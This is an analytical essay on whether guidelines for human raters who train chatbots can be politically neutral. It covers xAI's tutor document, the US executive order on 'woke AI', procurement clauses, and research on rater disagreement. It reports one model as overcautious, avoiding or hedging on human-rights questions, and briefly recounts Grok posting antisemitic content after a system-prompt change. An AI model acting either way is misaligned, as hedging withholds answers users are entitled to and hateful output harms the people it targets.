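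Equal treatment conflicts with the ambitious aim of having raters set aside all their values. It requires them to mark down an answer that is unfair to one side, and they can't do that without valuing fairness. If they set that value aside along with their politics, they would have no reason to prefer a balanced answer to a one-sided one, and the model would keep whatever slant it had learned in pre-training.

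So each of the four arguments can support the modest aim, under different conditions, but none supports the ambitious one. Under the modest aim, some comparisons, such as A against B, may end in a tie, and a company should accept that drawback openly. If it wants one of the two to win, it has to supply the reason itself and be prepared to defend it.

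## Whether neutral guidelines carry a viewpoint of their own

Once a company gives raters a reason to prefer answer A or answer B, critics can object that it has replaced the raters' viewpoint with its own and called the result neutral. The argument has four steps:

1. Two accurate and civil answers to a contested question may differ only in emphasis, and nobody can choose between them without a standard for what deserves emphasis.
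2. If raters set their own standards aside, the guidelines have to supply one.
3. Someone wrote that standard, and informed people with other values would have written a different one.
4. By calling the standard neutral, the company hides the fact that someone chose it.

The first three steps amount to a claim that neutral guidelines are impossible. If that is true, it applies to every company, including one that publishes all its rules. The last step is a claim about concealment, and whether it is true depends on what a particular company tells its raters and the public. Critics often treat the two claims as one, but more disclosure can answer only the charge of concealment.

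If a company tries to avoid favouring either answer at the second step by telling raters to record a tie between A and B, it is still giving them a rule, and that rule leaves the model's existing emphasis in place. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that taking no position favours whichever side is already stronger.

### Four choices behind a neutral rule

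A rule for contested questions requires someone to decide which questions are contested. OpenAI's "culture war" list included homosexuality, for instance, so a chatbot that followed the rules would offer to describe several viewpoints on it. This looks conservative in a country where almost everyone accepts same-sex relationships, because it reopens a question most people there consider closed. It looks liberal in a country that imprisons gay people, where many would object to the chatbot treating the question as open at all.

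Guidelines also have to treat some facts as settled, or raters will reward answers that give falsehoods equal time. Fisher and colleagues mention "Is climate change caused by human activity?" as a hard question for any fixed procedure. A rater who sees it as a scientific question will prefer a plain yes, while one who sees it as a political question will prefer an overview of opinions. The evidence strongly supports the plain yes, but the company still has to tell raters so, and some users will take that as a political stance. Claims such as "immigration lowers wages" are harder because the answer depends on the workers and years considered, and economists disagree. If the guidelines class that claim as settled, whether true or false, they give one side of the refugee debate an advantage.

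Asking for plain wording raises a similar difficulty. An answer about people who enter a country without permission has to use some term for them, and "illegal immigrants", "undocumented migrants" and "irregular migrants" each sound plain to some readers and loaded to others. The company can choose one term for everyone, or it can tell raters to accept whatever term the user chose, in which case the chatbot uses different terms with each side.

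A rater who checks for balance has to measure it from some midpoint. Suppose a country admits 50,000 refugees a year. A party with 40% of the vote wants to admit 10,000, one with 35% wants 30,000, and one with 25% wants 80,000. The midpoint is 50,000 if the rater uses current policy, 45,000 if the rater uses the point halfway between the outermost parties, and 30,000 if the rater uses the middle voter's position. If a tiny new party then proposes 300,000, the halfway point rises to 155,000, while the middle voter's position hardly moves. Using the middle voter is more stable, but it gives little weight to small groups' views. Fisher and colleagues also point out that a moderate view is itself a political position.

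Using current policy as a neutral starting point can also seem to favor that policy. Fisher and colleagues imagine a chatbot that is asked what share of a budget should go to schools and avoids the question by stating the present share. Some users would read that figure as an endorsement.

Even if a company makes all these choices carefully and in good faith, neither the user nor a rater who sees only the words "be balanced" knows how the company decided.

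### xAI's tutors and "woke ideology"

The clearest known case of a neutrality instruction that carries a viewpoint comes from xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok. In February 2025, Business Insider reported that a training document told xAI's raters, called tutors, to "be unbiased". The document also defined "woke ideology" as a source of bias and supplied approved answers to some questions. The report rests on leaked documents and staff accounts, so outsiders can't tell how closely tutors followed the instructions or whether xAI has changed them since.

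Snoswell's *How do you stop an AI model from turning Nazi?* gives more detail from the same investigation. Tutors were also supposed to watch for "cancel culture". Grok wasn't supposed to impose an opinion that confirmed or denied a user's bias, or to claim that both sides of a debate had merit when they didn't.

People in any party could accept the last two rules. OpenAI's guidelines had a similar rule against imposing opinions, and any serious standard needs a rule against false balance. The problem is that the document names only one side's ideology. Suppose a user asks why fewer women than men become engineers, and one answer stresses discrimination while another stresses differences in interests. A tutor following the document would check the first answer for woke ideology but would have no corresponding reason to check the second for the opposite assumption, so the ratings could still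 be lopsided even if the tutor set every personal opinion aside.

xAI does have a possible defence. Musk regards rival chatbots as left-leaning, and tests have often found such a lean. If a model starts out on the left, a company that wants it in the middle has to push it to the right, and raters who watch equally for both kinds of bias might push too weakly. That is a reasonable case for a correction. But a correction needs a target and some way of knowing when to stop, and a general warning about one ideology provides neither. Tutors would go on pushing in the same direction after the model had passed the middle. A company that wants a correction should also tell its raters that this is what they are doing, because "be unbiased" describes a different job.

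Later measurements suggest that xAI did shift Grok's answers, but not all in the same direction. FlowingData (2025) summarises a New York Times test that asked successive versions of the chatbot questions from an ideology survey. By 11 July 2025, xAI's updates had moved its answers to the right on more than half the questions, especially those about government and the economy. Its answers had moved to the left on about a third, mostly those about social issues such as abortion and discrimination. eWeek's *Elon Musk’s AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* reports that one answer changed overnight to name low fertility rates, a frequent theme of Musk's, as the greatest risk.

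Phan and colleagues also found that Grok 4.3 responded less consistently than competing models to requests from opposite political sides, but their results did not show which side the inconsistency favored.

None of these results can be confidently traced to the tutors, because xAI was changing other things too. When users noticed a shift to the right in July 2025, an expert quoted by Fortune (2025) attributed it to a change in Grok's system prompt, its standing instructions. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI had told Grok to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. Grok then posted antisemitic comments and praised Hitler, and xAI took it offline for a time. Musk blamed Grok's eagerness to please users, while an expert told Czopek that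 a single sentence in a prompt can drastically change a chatbot's answers. A company can evidently write its viewpoint into a standard and still not get the model it wanted.

The system prompts also show how much publication matters. In February 2025, users found that Grok had instructions to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI engineer blamed an employee who had acted alone, and the company removed the instruction. In May, after what it called another unauthorized change, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts and did so, which let outsiders quote and debate the July instruction about media bias. Snoswell concludes that Musk's approach is more honest than his competitors' because anyone can see his influence, but also more deceptive because he claims objectivity for a product that reflects his views. Both judgments can be right because publishing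 a system prompt doesn't reveal the guidelines that tutors used earlier in training.

### Assumptions that liberals may not notice

Guidelines can also carry assumptions that seem too obvious to count as political. When Fisher and colleagues tested how four leading models of the time handled political questions, they decided in advance that political opinion questions called for several reasonable viewpoints or an opinion openly labelled as one. They also wrote 48 statements based on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, turned them into questions, and decided that these needed a direct answer with no special effort at neutrality.

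Many people would agree, and no country voted against the declaration in 1948. But Saudi Arabia abstained, partly because the declaration includes a right to change one's religion. Someone who believes religious law should limit that right would regard it as one side of a dispute. A tester who places it in the category that needs no second viewpoint takes the liberal and secular side.

The results depend heavily on this choice. GPT-4o answered 64.6% of the human rights questions directly, as Fisher and colleagues wanted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet counted as overcautious because it gave several viewpoints 68.8% of the time and avoided the question another 16.7%. A critic of the declaration could conclude from the same figures that Claude was the more neutral model.

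This doesn't mean that Fisher and colleagues chose badly. Requiring two sides on whether governments may torture people would also have taken a stance, by treating a near-universal prohibition as an open question. They are also open about the viewpoint in their work, describing their collection of questions as US-centric and their choices of ideal response as subjective.

Instructions about manners can also introduce a political lean. Most major chatbots lean left in tests, and eWeek reports that researchers attribute this partly to the training data and partly to training methods that encourage "kind and fair" responses. On the refugee item, a rater asked to reward kindness might choose answer A because it opens with people in danger. A rater who thinks a government should first be kind to its own poorest residents would choose B. The guideline names no party or policy, and its writer may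 have been thinking only of politeness, so people are unlikely to check it for political bias.

### The US order on "woke AI"

Since July 2025, the US government has had its own definition of a neutral model. It comes from an executive order that Trump signed that month, which applies to the language models that federal agencies buy. Under the official text, the Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), agencies may buy only models whose developers followed two principles:

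- *Truth-seeking.* A model should answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- *Ideological neutrality.* A model should be a nonpartisan tool that doesn't manipulate its responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

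The order's opening section describes DEI in AI broadly. Its description includes distorting facts about race or sex, which almost anyone would oppose, and incorporating concepts such as unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism. Scholars and voters disagree about how much those concepts explain. A rater who marked down every answer that used them would be taking a side, as would a rater who required them. The order names no right-wing dogma, so it has the same asymmetry as xAI's tutor document.

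Its defenders appeal to accuracy. In a fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), the White House argued that Trump was protecting Americans from AI outputs that ideologies like DEI had made less accurate. The order cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders, and a model that refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but did so for other groups.

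If the descriptions are fair, these are failings that a company should correct. But the truth-seeking principle already rules out inaccurate pictures of the founders, and a rule that treats all races alike would deal with the refusals. Neither correction requires a government to name one ideology as the example of bias, so the defence supports the general rules better than it supports the example.

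The order is less restrictive than its title suggests, because its second principle makes an exception for judgments that users can readily find out about. Trump also told the White House budget office to let vendors meet their transparency duty by disclosing documents such as system prompts, specifications and evaluations. A developer could apparently build in an ideological judgment, disclose it and still comply. The order therefore combines a contestable definition of neutrality with a rule against concealment that would bind progressive and conservative developers equally.

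Russell Vought, who directs the budget office, issued the guidance for agencies in December 2025. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, restated the ban on ideological dogmas but left out "such as DEI", which makes the wording symmetrical. At a minimum, agencies have to ask vendors for:

- an acceptable use policy
- a summary document about the model, its data or the larger system
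- resources that help people use the product properly
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles

Agencies can ask for more, including system prompts and the results of bias tests, such as those using paired prompts on political topics. Vought's memo doesn't mention the guidelines that human raters follow. An agency may still request them, but it could also find a model compliant without learning what its raters had to reward. Hickok (2026) criticised the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. An agency that accepts a vendor's own bias test usually also accepts the vendor's definition of bias.

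Federal contracts have since diverged. The General Services Administration (GSA), a major purchaser for the government, consulted on a contract clause in the summer of 2026. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies had major objections to the draft, including to its "unbiased AI principles". The GSA issued the final clause on 28 September, effective 19 October, according to Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026).

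That phrase and the ban on partisan or ideological judgments have mostly disappeared from the final version. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* explains that contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have a model answer factual questions accurately and objectively. But the government may run automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", among other things. Someone will have to decide whether an unprompted mention of systemic racism or border security counts as such content. Will (2026) found in *‘Hallelujah’* that some earlier commenters were relieved by the clause but still worried about how it would work in practice.

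The Pentagon kept the original language. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reported in October that its contracting office had sent acquisition leaders a memo supporting both principles. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* describes the new terms, which give contractors 15 business days to respond to a written notice about an output that seems to violate them. The order and Vought's memo remain in force, though the memo lapses in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. A vendor selling the same model to both agencies could therefore face an explicit neutrality requirement in one contract and little more than a duty to be factual in the other.

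### What written principles leave undecided

Even neutrally worded guidelines don't decide every comparison. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much such guidelines leave to whoever applies them. They took 21 principles, including being helpful, rejecting cruelty and protecting free speech, from Collective Constitutional AI, a project that drew on public input to write rules for a chatbot. GPT-4o then judged which answer, if either, each principle favoured in thousands of pairs from two public collections of human ratings, one from Anthropic and one called PKU-SafeRLHF.

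Every pair falls into one of three categories:

- *Consensus.* At least one principle favours an answer, and no principle favours the other one. The rater has nothing left to decide.
- *Conflict.* One principle favours the first answer and another favours the second. The rater has to decide which principle matters more.
- *Indifference.* No principle favours either answer. The rater can choose freely, and no rule can explain the choice.

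About 15–20% of the pairs involved conflict, and the rest were cases of consensus or indifference. The refugee item could easily be a case of indifference or conflict, the two categories in which the guidelines don't decide the answer. If the guidelines require only accuracy, civility and not taking sides, they don't favor A or B, so the item is a case of indifference. If the company adds one rule to put the people most affected first and another to put the user's country first, the rules conflict.

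A longer rulebook doesn't necessarily solve this. Buyl and colleagues reason that extra principles would probably reduce indifference but produce more conflict, while removing or narrowing controversial principles would reduce conflict but leave more pairs that no principle covers. A company can write a rule to close a particular gap, but it can't expect to close all of them.

When two principles conflict, raters' choices show which one they put first. Buyl and colleagues counted the principle that matched the rater's choice as the winner of each conflict, then ranked the principles with a formula much like the Bradley-Terry model. In Anthropic's data, the principles that won most often were rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. Being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech ranked near the bottom.

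That order makes sense for this part of Anthropic's data, which was about avoiding harm. But much of the viewpoint is in the order, which a list of principles doesn't show. Someone who values free speech highly could see it on the list and approve, without knowing that other principles usually outweighed it. Two companies could publish identical lists and train very different models by ranking the items differently.

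Human raters also departed from consensus in 28.9% of such cases in Anthropic's data and 14.4% in the other collection. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which is too harsh. Anthropic had asked its workers to use their own sense of what was harmful, so they had never agreed to follow the 21 principles. GPT-4o may also have misjudged which answer a principle favoured, and Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that even applying "reject cruelty" takes discretion. The figures show how often raters' choices differed from one model's reading of a list written later, not how often trained raters would depart from rules their employer had given them.

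### Replacing raters with an AI grader

A company could respond by replacing its human raters with a language model that applies its written standard. Anthropic pioneered a version of this called constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers using a list of principles. Unlike human raters, the model doesn't vote, come from a particular place or get tired. But someone at the company, or someone it consulted, still wrote the list, and the model needs its own way of resolving whatever the list leaves open.

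Anthropic's early method illustrates how an author's choices persist. In a description quoted by Buyl and colleagues, Anthropic explained that the model draws one principle each time it compares two answers and uses each principle many times during training. If every principle is equally likely to be drawn, a list with ten principles about avoiding harm and one about free expression gives avoiding harm ten times as much influence. The author would have set that priority by writing more principles about one subject, perhaps without noticing.

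Buyl and colleagues also compared several AI graders with human raters. In the table, "departures" is how often a grader went against a consensus of the 21 principles. "Different order" is the share of pairs of principles that the grader ranked in the opposite order from the human raters, from 0% for identical rankings to 100% for reversed ones. Each cell gives the figure for Anthropic's data first.

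| Who judged the answers | Departures | Different order |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 28.9% / 14.4% | – |
| Reward model (Llama 3 8B) trained on their ratings | 21.8% / 13.6% | 14.3% / 15.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.65% / 0.93% | 35.1% / 25.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% / 6.9% | 36.6% / 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% / 7.67% | 52.8% / 16.1% |

GPT-4o appears to follow the principles almost perfectly, but its own judgments also determined what each principle required, so the comparison mostly measured its self-consistency. An AI grader can apply one reading of a standard very consistently, but that is no more evidence of neutrality than close agreement among human raters would be. The same caution applies to OpenAI's own test for political bias.

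The last column shows that the choice of grader matters too. On Anthropic's data, DeepSeek-V3 reversed the human raters' order for about half of all pairs of principles, roughly as many as a random ranking would. GPT-4o and Claude reversed fewer, but still more than a third. A company that switches graders may therefore change which principles take priority, even if it keeps the same specification.

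A company also cannot assume that its preferred ranking will reach the finished model. Buyl and colleagues trained a Llama model with a reward model that matched the human raters fairly well, but the Llama model's ranking stayed far from the raters' ranking. It put 69.0% of pairs in the opposite order before training and 71.2% afterwards. The researchers measured this by asking the model to choose between answers, but the answers it wrote itself may have changed more.

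A hidden viewpoint in a rating standard is easier to detect with AI graders than with human raters. A company can change one sentence of the standard, such as replacing "woke ideology" with "any political ideology", then rerun the same comparisons and count how many ratings change. The test would be less reliable with human raters, who would remember the items or change their habits between runs. Outsiders benefit only if the company publishes the results or lets someone else run the test.

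### Neutrality as a matter of degree

Fisher and colleagues accept that neutrality is impossible. They argue that the ideal rests on values such as tolerance and civility, and that no point on the political spectrum is free of politics. No one can fully check whether an answer is neutral either, since its consequences are uncertain and its author's intentions are hidden. But they adopt the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality comes in degrees, and describe eight ways of getting closer to it.

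| Approach | What it could mean for the refugee question | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Decline to answer | Unhelpful, and can withhold information people need |
| Avoid | Give related facts only | The choice of facts can look like an endorsement |
| Present reasonable viewpoints | Set out cases for and against | Someone decides what is reasonable |
| Label the answer | Give an opinion marked as one-sided | The opinion can still influence people |
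| Treat all users alike | Same answer whatever the user's politics | Less suited to each person |
| Mirror the user | Match each user's own leaning | Can reinforce existing bias |
| Disclose the system's leanings | Publish tests and likely sources of bias | Disclosure doesn't remove the bias |
| Encourage varied systems | Let users choose among chatbots | Users may not know how each one leans |

A company can't follow all of this advice, since it can't both treat every user alike and mirror each user's politics. Choosing an approach is another value judgment, but some value judgments are more widely acceptable than others. Supporters and opponents of admitting refugees could both accept a rule that raters should mark down false figures on either side, because it depends on valuing truth and equal treatment. A rule that raters should prefer the case for admission depends on a conclusion about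 refugees that only supporters could accept.

The argument that neutrality is impossible therefore refutes a company's claim that its guidelines contain no values. It doesn't undermine the more modest aim that no rater should reward an answer for agreeing with them, since raters can follow that rule without having a neutral viewpoint. It also gives no reason to go back to raters' own opinions, which aren't neutral either.

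The concealment claim is more damaging, but companies can address it. People can quote a written standard, while a rater's private leaning may be invisible even to the rater. The GSA revised its clause after receiving more than 75 comments that summer, and removed most of the wording that companies had objected to. Tutors at xAI worked under a document that the public knows about only because someone leaked it. Publication doesn't guarantee good rules, as Trump's order shows, but it lets critics point to three words in a definition and explain what is wrong with them.

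Publishing the guidelines has limits too. Fisher and colleagues cite research showing that a biased model can influence people's political decisions even when they know about the bias. A company could also appear to answer the charge of concealment by publishing an admirable list of principles, while keeping private the rankings, examples and borderline cases that determine how raters judge the refugee item.

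The remaining objection is to calling guidelines neutral while withholding the definitions, approved answers and priorities that decide contested items. It applies to xAI's tutor document, and it would also apply to a progressive company that kept a similar document about right-wing ideology. It doesn't apply to a company that tells raters to prefer answers that begin with the people a decision affects most, publishes that rule with worked examples, and admits that many opponents of immigration would have chosen a different rule.

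## What is lost when raters withhold their values

When raters apply a company's rule instead of their own values, the company can lose information about what they prefer, even if it publishes the rule and admits that other people would have chosen a different one. Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer answer A on the refugee item and 40 prefer answer B. The company tells them to choose whichever answer begins with the effects on the user's country, and all 100 choose B. Nobody looking at those ratings could tell that most of the raters preferred A, or that they had disagreed at all.

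Pluralists hold that several conflicting sets of values can be reasonable and that a system should leave room for them. They object to neutrality training mainly because they see raters' values as evidence of what different people find acceptable or harmful, and training that produces agreement removes that evidence.

### Disagreement as information

González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, base the objection on the philosophy of science. Knowledge is spread across people in different social positions, so no single group has all of it. People tend to overlook their own assumptions until they meet someone who doesn't share them. During the Covid pandemic, for example, social scientists and managers of retirement homes helped expose doubtful assumptions in epidemic models and an excessive focus on health over concerns such as social justice.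 By the same reasoning, a developer that draws on varied raters and preserves their differences should get a more reliable model as well as a fairer one.

González Barman and colleagues suggest reversing the neutrality instruction by asking some raters to judge as liberals and others as leftists or conservatives, so that each group checks the others. The raters as a whole could then be balanced without each one having to be. But the developer would still have to decide how many raters to assign to each group and how to combine their ratings.

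Xu, Santosh T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, distinguish errors, such as misreading the instructions or clicking the wrong button, from legitimate differences between people. They cite research that found disagreement in over 30% of the examples in two public preference datasets and attributed fewer than a quarter of those cases to pure error. They want developers to preserve legitimate differences as a *Selbstzweck*, Kant's term for something worth pursuing for its own sake, and not only when doing so improves performance.

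Their own examples show why that goes too far. In one, two raters disagree about whether an AI would need a body to be sentient. In another, they disagree about whether a list of blue cocktail recipes should start with a friendly introduction. Neither rater is mistaken about the cocktails, but a company wrongs nobody by picking one style. Kant's principle is about how to treat people, and respecting raters doesn't require preserving every difference between their labels. The objection depends only on the weaker claim that some disagreement is useful information.

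How much a company loses also depends on how it would have used the information about raters' values. If it has one rater per comparison, or keeps only the majority's choice, it loses most of the disagreement anyway. It could also survey the public separately to learn where people disagree, and have its raters apply a rule. The pluralist's best reply is that a survey covers only the disagreements its designers thought to ask about, while raters who judge freely may react to something nobody expected.

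Some evidence suggests that keeping raters' disagreements improves a model. Ali and colleagues reduced toxicity more by training on every rating than by training on majority ratings. But each reply had about three raters, so the full set had about three times as many examples, and the extra data could explain part of the gain.

### Harms that other people miss

González Barman and colleagues also argue that marginalised people can be especially good at spotting hidden problems, because they may know both the mainstream view and how it looks from outside. Their example is from primatology, where researchers used to explain social hierarchies mainly by what males did, and recognised females' active role only after more women had joined the field.

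The ratings that Ali and colleagues collected give this claim limited support. The replies all concerned gender, and men rated them about 18% less toxic and 21% less stereotypically biased than women did (again, probably in terms of odds). One would expect this if women more readily notice hostility towards women, though it doesn't show whose ratings were right. Women's agreement with one another about toxicity was only 0.38, the same as men's, so a company couldn't hire a few women and assume it had learned what women object to.

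Much of what affected people notice is also factual. Suppose a rater who once applied for asylum sees that answer A recommends a legal route that is closed to almost everyone in practice. An instruction to be neutral gives this rater no reason to keep quiet, and a colleague with no experience of the asylum system can check the claim. The same was true in primatology, where anyone could look for the females' role once someone had pointed it out. The argument is therefore a stronger case for hiring varied raters and letting them explain their ratings than for having them vote according to their values. If the former asylum seeker only chooses B, and nine other raters choose A, the ratings don't show the reason.

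A badly worded neutrality instruction could still suppress such knowledge. People often feel that something is wrong before they can say why, and a rater who has been told to disregard feelings may dismiss the reaction too early. A company can reduce this risk by asking raters to describe these reactions in a comment, even if the guidelines don't let the reactions change the rating.

### When an agreement test becomes a values test

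A company can also lose raters' values before any rating starts, by hiring only people who agree with its staff. Suppose candidates take a test in which a share *c* of the items is contested. One candidate rejects the designers' answer on every contested item but matches it on all the others. The candidate's score is:

agreement = 1 − c

If the pass mark is 75%, this candidate would fail any test with more than 25% contested items, despite making no mistakes.

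Real candidates also make mistakes on uncontested items. If this candidate matches the designers on 90% of them, agreement falls to 0.9 × (1 − *c*), and the candidate fails once *c* exceeds about 17%. A careless candidate who shares the designers' values and matches them on 78% of all items would still pass, so the company would reject the more careful rater for having different values.

Ouyang and colleagues used a rough cutoff of 75% agreement with their own labels. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether this screened out people who disagreed on contested items, because the share of such items in the test is not public. If the test resembled the training prompts, under 9% of which asked for opinions or moral judgments, someone who disagreed with the researchers on every contested item could still have scored above 90%. But the share could have been much higher, because candidates had to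 flag sensitive political text.

A company can avoid the problem by scoring competence only on uncontested items. It can use the contested ones to find out what candidates think, or to test whether they can apply a written rule they disagree with. Someone still has to decide which items are contested, and staff who share the same values may miss some.

### Asking raters for their own opinions

For the five-country project in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, researchers at Meta told raters to go by personal opinion only, the opposite of a neutrality instruction. The 3,603 raters made 233,319 comparisons for the dataset, Community Alignment, and gave written reasons for 44% of them. At least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of answers, so a developer can see how opinion divides on those sets.

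The researchers had first surveyed nationally representative samples from the same countries, 15,000 people in all, to measure how widely preferences vary. They used two scales from research on global values. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from "survival" values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to "self-expression", which emphasises individual autonomy. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel or writing help. For most prompts, participants chose from an answer reflecting each end of one scale, a balanced answer, and a standard answer from one of Meta's Llama models.

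Preferences varied widely within every country. But when 21 leading models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their scores were on the secular and self-expression sides. Only 41% of participants' scores fell within the models' range.

The other 59% didn't necessarily want traditional answers. People's scores clustered around the balanced midpoint, so a more balanced model might suit many of them. But a score near the middle could come from someone who always chose the balanced answer or from someone who chose each extreme half the time. The models' scores also depend on an AI judge that was right 80–91% of the time on answers whose values the researchers already knew.

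Because models give similar answers, even raters who are frank about their values can't always express them. If a user writes, "I'm struggling with a loss," a religious rater might want the chatbot to mention the comfort of faith, but can't express that preference if all the candidate answers are secular. When the researchers drew four answers from a model in the usual way, the set included a traditional answer only 15% of the time and a survival-oriented one 30% of the time, on average across models. When they asked a model to write four answers together that represented diverse values, those figures rose to 60% and 53%.

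These more varied answers also made values easier to teach. The researchers used four standard methods to steer models towards each end of the two scales. All four worked poorly with conventionally generated answers, even answers from 21 different models, and substantially better with the varied sets. The experiments used prompts from PRISM, an earlier collection of ratings, so they tested the way of generating answers and not the opinions of the 3,603 raters. The results show that a developer can teach a model a chosen set of values, but not that one model can satisfy people whose values conflict.

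### Using public opinion to revise the rules

OpenAI has also asked people for their own preferences, but used them to revise its Model Spec. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants ranked four answers to each prompt by their own preference, explained their choices and wrote criteria for judging the answers. OpenAI chose prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, and three of the four answers represented different opinions about how best to respond.

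OpenAI then had a language model rank the same answers according to the Spec. Participants agreed with these rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% is only a rough measure of support for the rules, because the Spec can be interpreted in several ways and the ranking model had learned from human preference data.

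To turn the gaps into proposals, OpenAI had a researcher read participants' explanations and a reasoning model look for patterns of disagreement. It adopted some of the proposals for the next version of the Spec, including clarifications of existing wording. It postponed others and rejected some on principle or because they weren't feasible. Its reviewers considered, for example, whether a more permissive rule could allow mass manipulation, a risk that people judging one answer at a time have little reason to think about.

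OpenAI's survey gave the public some influence over the rules without having each rater apply personal values. But it did little for pluralism. OpenAI concentrated on participants' shared preferences and left their disagreements for future research, even though it acknowledged that no single default would satisfy everyone. OpenAI also never asked participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

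### Majorities and prejudiced raters

Asking for honest opinions doesn't protect minorities if the developer then pools the ratings to train a single model, since training can turn a modest majority's preference into the answer the model gives almost every time. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) point out in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that such a model may not even satisfy users on average. Suppose 60 people slightly prefer A and 40 strongly prefer B, and everyone always picks the answer they prefer. A wins by 60 to 40, although B might make people happier overall. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, defend standard training as a decent way to maximise average satisfaction if developers cap the reward scores, but even the best average can leave some people badly served.

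Some raters' opinions are also prejudiced, and telling raters to follow their own opinions lets them act on those prejudices. A small group can decide the result when the other raters are evenly divided. Suppose 45 raters prefer answer A, 45 prefer answer B, and another 10 mark down any answer that portrays refugees sympathetically. If those 10 see A as more sympathetic, B wins 55 to 45, which can be enough to give the trained model a clear lean towards B.

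A neutrality instruction at least tells prejudiced raters not to act on their prejudice, and gives a reviewer grounds to reject their ratings. It won't stop people who don't realise they are prejudiced. But a company that has asked raters for their personal opinions has little basis for objecting to prejudiced ones.

### Opinions made up on the spot

The pluralist objection assumes that raters have values for their ratings to reveal. Ghafouri and colleagues question this by comparing people's repeated ratings of the same or similar material. One person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 to the same exchange, in which a user said "Hello" and the chatbot greeted them and offered help. Another gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. In PRISM, the typical rater's scores differed by at least 15 points on more than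 half of the similar pairs they rated.

Inconsistent scores for a greeting are weak evidence about how raters judge contested questions, though. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which someone had given identical material clearly different scores. They judged that the rater had no real preference in 25 of these, all of which were generic or factual exchanges. Only four of the 44 cases involved value-laden content. In one of those, a rater gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. That rater may well have had values but weighed them differently each time.

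The finding that 18.6% of harm verdicts flipped without the most inconsistent raters needs more caution, because Ghafouri and colleagues don't clearly reproduce it in their appendix. In that simulation, they repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took the majority verdict. Using only the more consistent half of the raters flipped the verdict on 17 prompts, and using only the less consistent half flipped it on 11. Seventeen would be 18.6% of about 91 prompts, but the appendix doesn't give the total. It also doesn't compare these results with results from a random half of the raters, which would probably flip some close verdicts by chance.

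The measure of inconsistency is questionable too. For this analysis, Ghafouri and colleagues compared how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much random selections of that person's ratings varied. It didn't check whether people gave the same item the same rating twice. A rater who judged one self-harm prompt dangerous and another harmless could therefore look inconsistent for drawing a sensible distinction.

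Filtering out the less consistent half of raters also changed which values counted. The remaining raters scored prompts about 13 points more harmful on a 100-point scale, so the verdicts became stricter. A company that meant only to remove unreliable raters would also have removed many of the more permissive ones, much as an agreement test can remove dissenters. The 18.6% figure is therefore best read as rough evidence that harm verdicts depend on who is in the pool, not that nearly a fifth of harm labels were wrong.

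The same ratings also contain real information about people's views. *PluriHarms* (2026), which collected these harm judgments from raters in the United States, found that predictions tailored to individuals matched the ratings significantly better than predictions based on consensus. That would be hard to explain if the ratings were mostly random.

Other evidence suggests that people can hold their choices weakly. In an experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), people compared unfamiliar texts, and when their stated preference was secretly swapped, they failed to notice 91% of the time. Some may have had no real preference, while others may have had one but forgotten which text was which.

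Unstable opinions weaken the case for asking raters what they personally think, but simply telling raters to be neutral doesn't solve the problem, because a rater with no settled view has nothing to set aside. A company that wants opinions can check their stability by repeating some items later. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of items would add about 5% to the cost, and they also recommend letting raters answer "unsure".

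Repeating items won't reveal when raters understand a question differently from one another. One rater may always take "helpful" to mean informative, while another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both would answer consistently, and their disagreement could be mistaken for a clash of values.

### Who decides which values count

Pluralists don't usually want to count every opinion. González Barman and colleagues ask whether a company should include views such as the implicitly sexist outlook of a Christian fundamentalist, and who should define the range of reasonable views. They propose that a panel with varied perspectives write the instructions for raters, within limits based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They see the declaration as a minimum that many countries have already agreed on, at least in law.

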